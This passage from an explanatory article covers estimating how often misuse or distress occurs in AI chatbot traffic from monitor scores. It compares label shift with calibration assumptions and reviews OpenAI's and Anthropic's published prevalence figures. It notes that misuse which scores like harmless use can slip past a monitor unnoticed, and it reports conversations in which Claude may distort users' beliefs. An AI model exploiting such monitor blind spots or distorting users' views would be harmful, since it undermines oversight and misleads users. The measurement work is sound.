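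Even small changes in harmless traffic can distort the estimates. Suppose a monitor has an FPR of 1% on ordinary traffic and, like Fomin's probes, 17.4% on emails. If emails grow to 1 in 200 harmless exchanges, its overall FPR rises to 1.08%. The next table shows the effect on a service with 10 million exchanges a day. Before the change, 90% of harmless exchanges score low, 9% medium and 1% high, and the shares for harmful exchanges are 2%, 8% and 90%. The estimates use the Rogan–Gladen formula and count high scores as flags.

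| What happened | Low scores | Medium scores | High scores | Estimated base rate | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8,999,120 | 899,990 | 100,890 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Misuse rose tenfold | 8,991,200 | 899,900 | 108,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| FPR rose to 1.08% | 8,991,200 | 899,900 | 108,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| FPR rose to 1.08%, and more harmless exchanges scored medium | 8,891,200 | 999,900 | 108,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
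| Misuse rose tenfold, and the new misuse scored like harmless use | 8,999,120 | 899,990 | 100,890 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The operator can detect only one of the three failures from the scores alone. It is the one in which more harmless exchanges score medium. Under label shift, the estimated base rate implies 899,900 medium scores, but the operator counts 999,900. Lipton and colleagues propose a general form of this check, in which the operator reweights the old labeled data to match the estimated base rate and compares it with new traffic. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, something besides the base rate has changed.

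The comparison can also use other features of the exchanges, such as their language or topic, which might reveal a new harmless use that the scores don't reveal. This would show that a new kind of exchange had appeared, but not whether it was harmful.

If the FPR rises to 1.08% and only high scores become more common, the score counts match those from a tenfold rise in misuse. Reviewing flagged exchanges distinguishes the two cases, because precision is 8.3% if misuse has risen and 0.8% if it has not. If the new misuse scores like harmless use, the score counts don't change and precision rises only from 0.89% to 0.98%, so an operator who relied on unlabeled scores or reviewed flags would miss a tenfold increase in misuse. A random audit of 10,000 exchanges would find about ten harmful ones instead of one.

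*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares label shift with the opposite assumption, a stable calibration curve, which means that the probability that an exchange with a given score is harmful stays the same while the distribution of scores can change. Suppose the number of high scores rises from 100,890 to 108,900, as above. If each high-scoring exchange is as likely to be harmful as before, the estimate rises from 1,000 harmful exchanges a day to about 1,070, whereas assuming label shift gives an estimate of 10,000.

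If the number of high scores fell to 99,000, assuming label shift would give a negative estimate, which the operator would have to replace with zero. Assuming a stable calibration curve would give about 980. Wu and Resnick explain that, in general, the first assumption amplifies changes in the scores and the second dampens them. They also show that the choice of assumption matters less with better classifiers.

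Wu and Resnick applied both approaches to comments on news topics, using crowdworkers' labels of comments from August 2021 to estimate the share of toxic comments in each week of 2022. They warn that new terms that appear after a classifier is trained can cause it to make more errors. Overall, they estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. With shares this high, the estimate is still usable despite modest errors in the TPR and FPR, but it would not be at a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

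No single method is sufficient. Flag counts show a change within a day but can't identify its cause. Reviewing flags separates caught misuse from false alarms. Only an audit that includes low-scoring exchanges can detect misuse that the monitor has stopped catching, and it may take weeks. Whichever estimate an operator uses, its upper end matters most for setting a threshold, as explained in the section on threshold rules.

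### Published figures for AI systems

AI companies have published a few estimates of how often rare events occur in conversations, mostly signs of distress or unhealthy reliance rather than misuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three categories. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions.

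| Source | What it estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users, 0.01% of messages |
| OpenAI | Signs of suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.05% of messages |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users, 0.03% of messages |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | 0.076% of conversations |
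| Sharma and colleagues | Evidence that a user's view of reality was distorted | 0.048% of conversations |

The base rate depends heavily on whether it counts users or messages. The share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages with such signs, because one such message in a week is enough to count a user. The definitions can also differ. For suicide, OpenAI's figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

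OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change, and says future figures may not be comparable. The categories overlap, so their figures cannot be added together. OpenAI also says its detection must accept some false positives to find a useful share of cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease.

But it published no TPR, FPR or margin of error with these estimates. If its system wrongly counted 1 in 20,000 ordinary messages as showing signs of psychosis or mania, about half of the 0.01% would be false positives. The figures are reasonable evidence that such messages are rare, but weak evidence of their exact rate.

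Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the severity of the rest. In tests against human labels, the first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the second model's ratings were within one severity level of the human rating.

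Sampling error alone would put the 0.076% estimate between about 0.072% and 0.080%. Classification errors could easily matter more. If the models had a TPR of 90%, the estimate would rise to 0.084%. If they also mistakenly rated 0.03% of the other conversations as severe, it would fall to 0.051%. They could make such a mistake by rating a moderate case one level too high. Sharma and colleagues think their estimates of distortion that had actually happened are probably a lower bound, because users may never notice the distortion or return to mention it.

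The study doesn't provide a base rate for misuse because its first stage also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent. Pinterest measures violations every day but keeps the absolute levels confidential.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for changes over time in conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute it to them, because the kinds of people who give feedback may also have changed. Random samples of all conversations from each quarter would rule out that explanation. People would have to label part of each sample to rule out a change in the classifier's errors.
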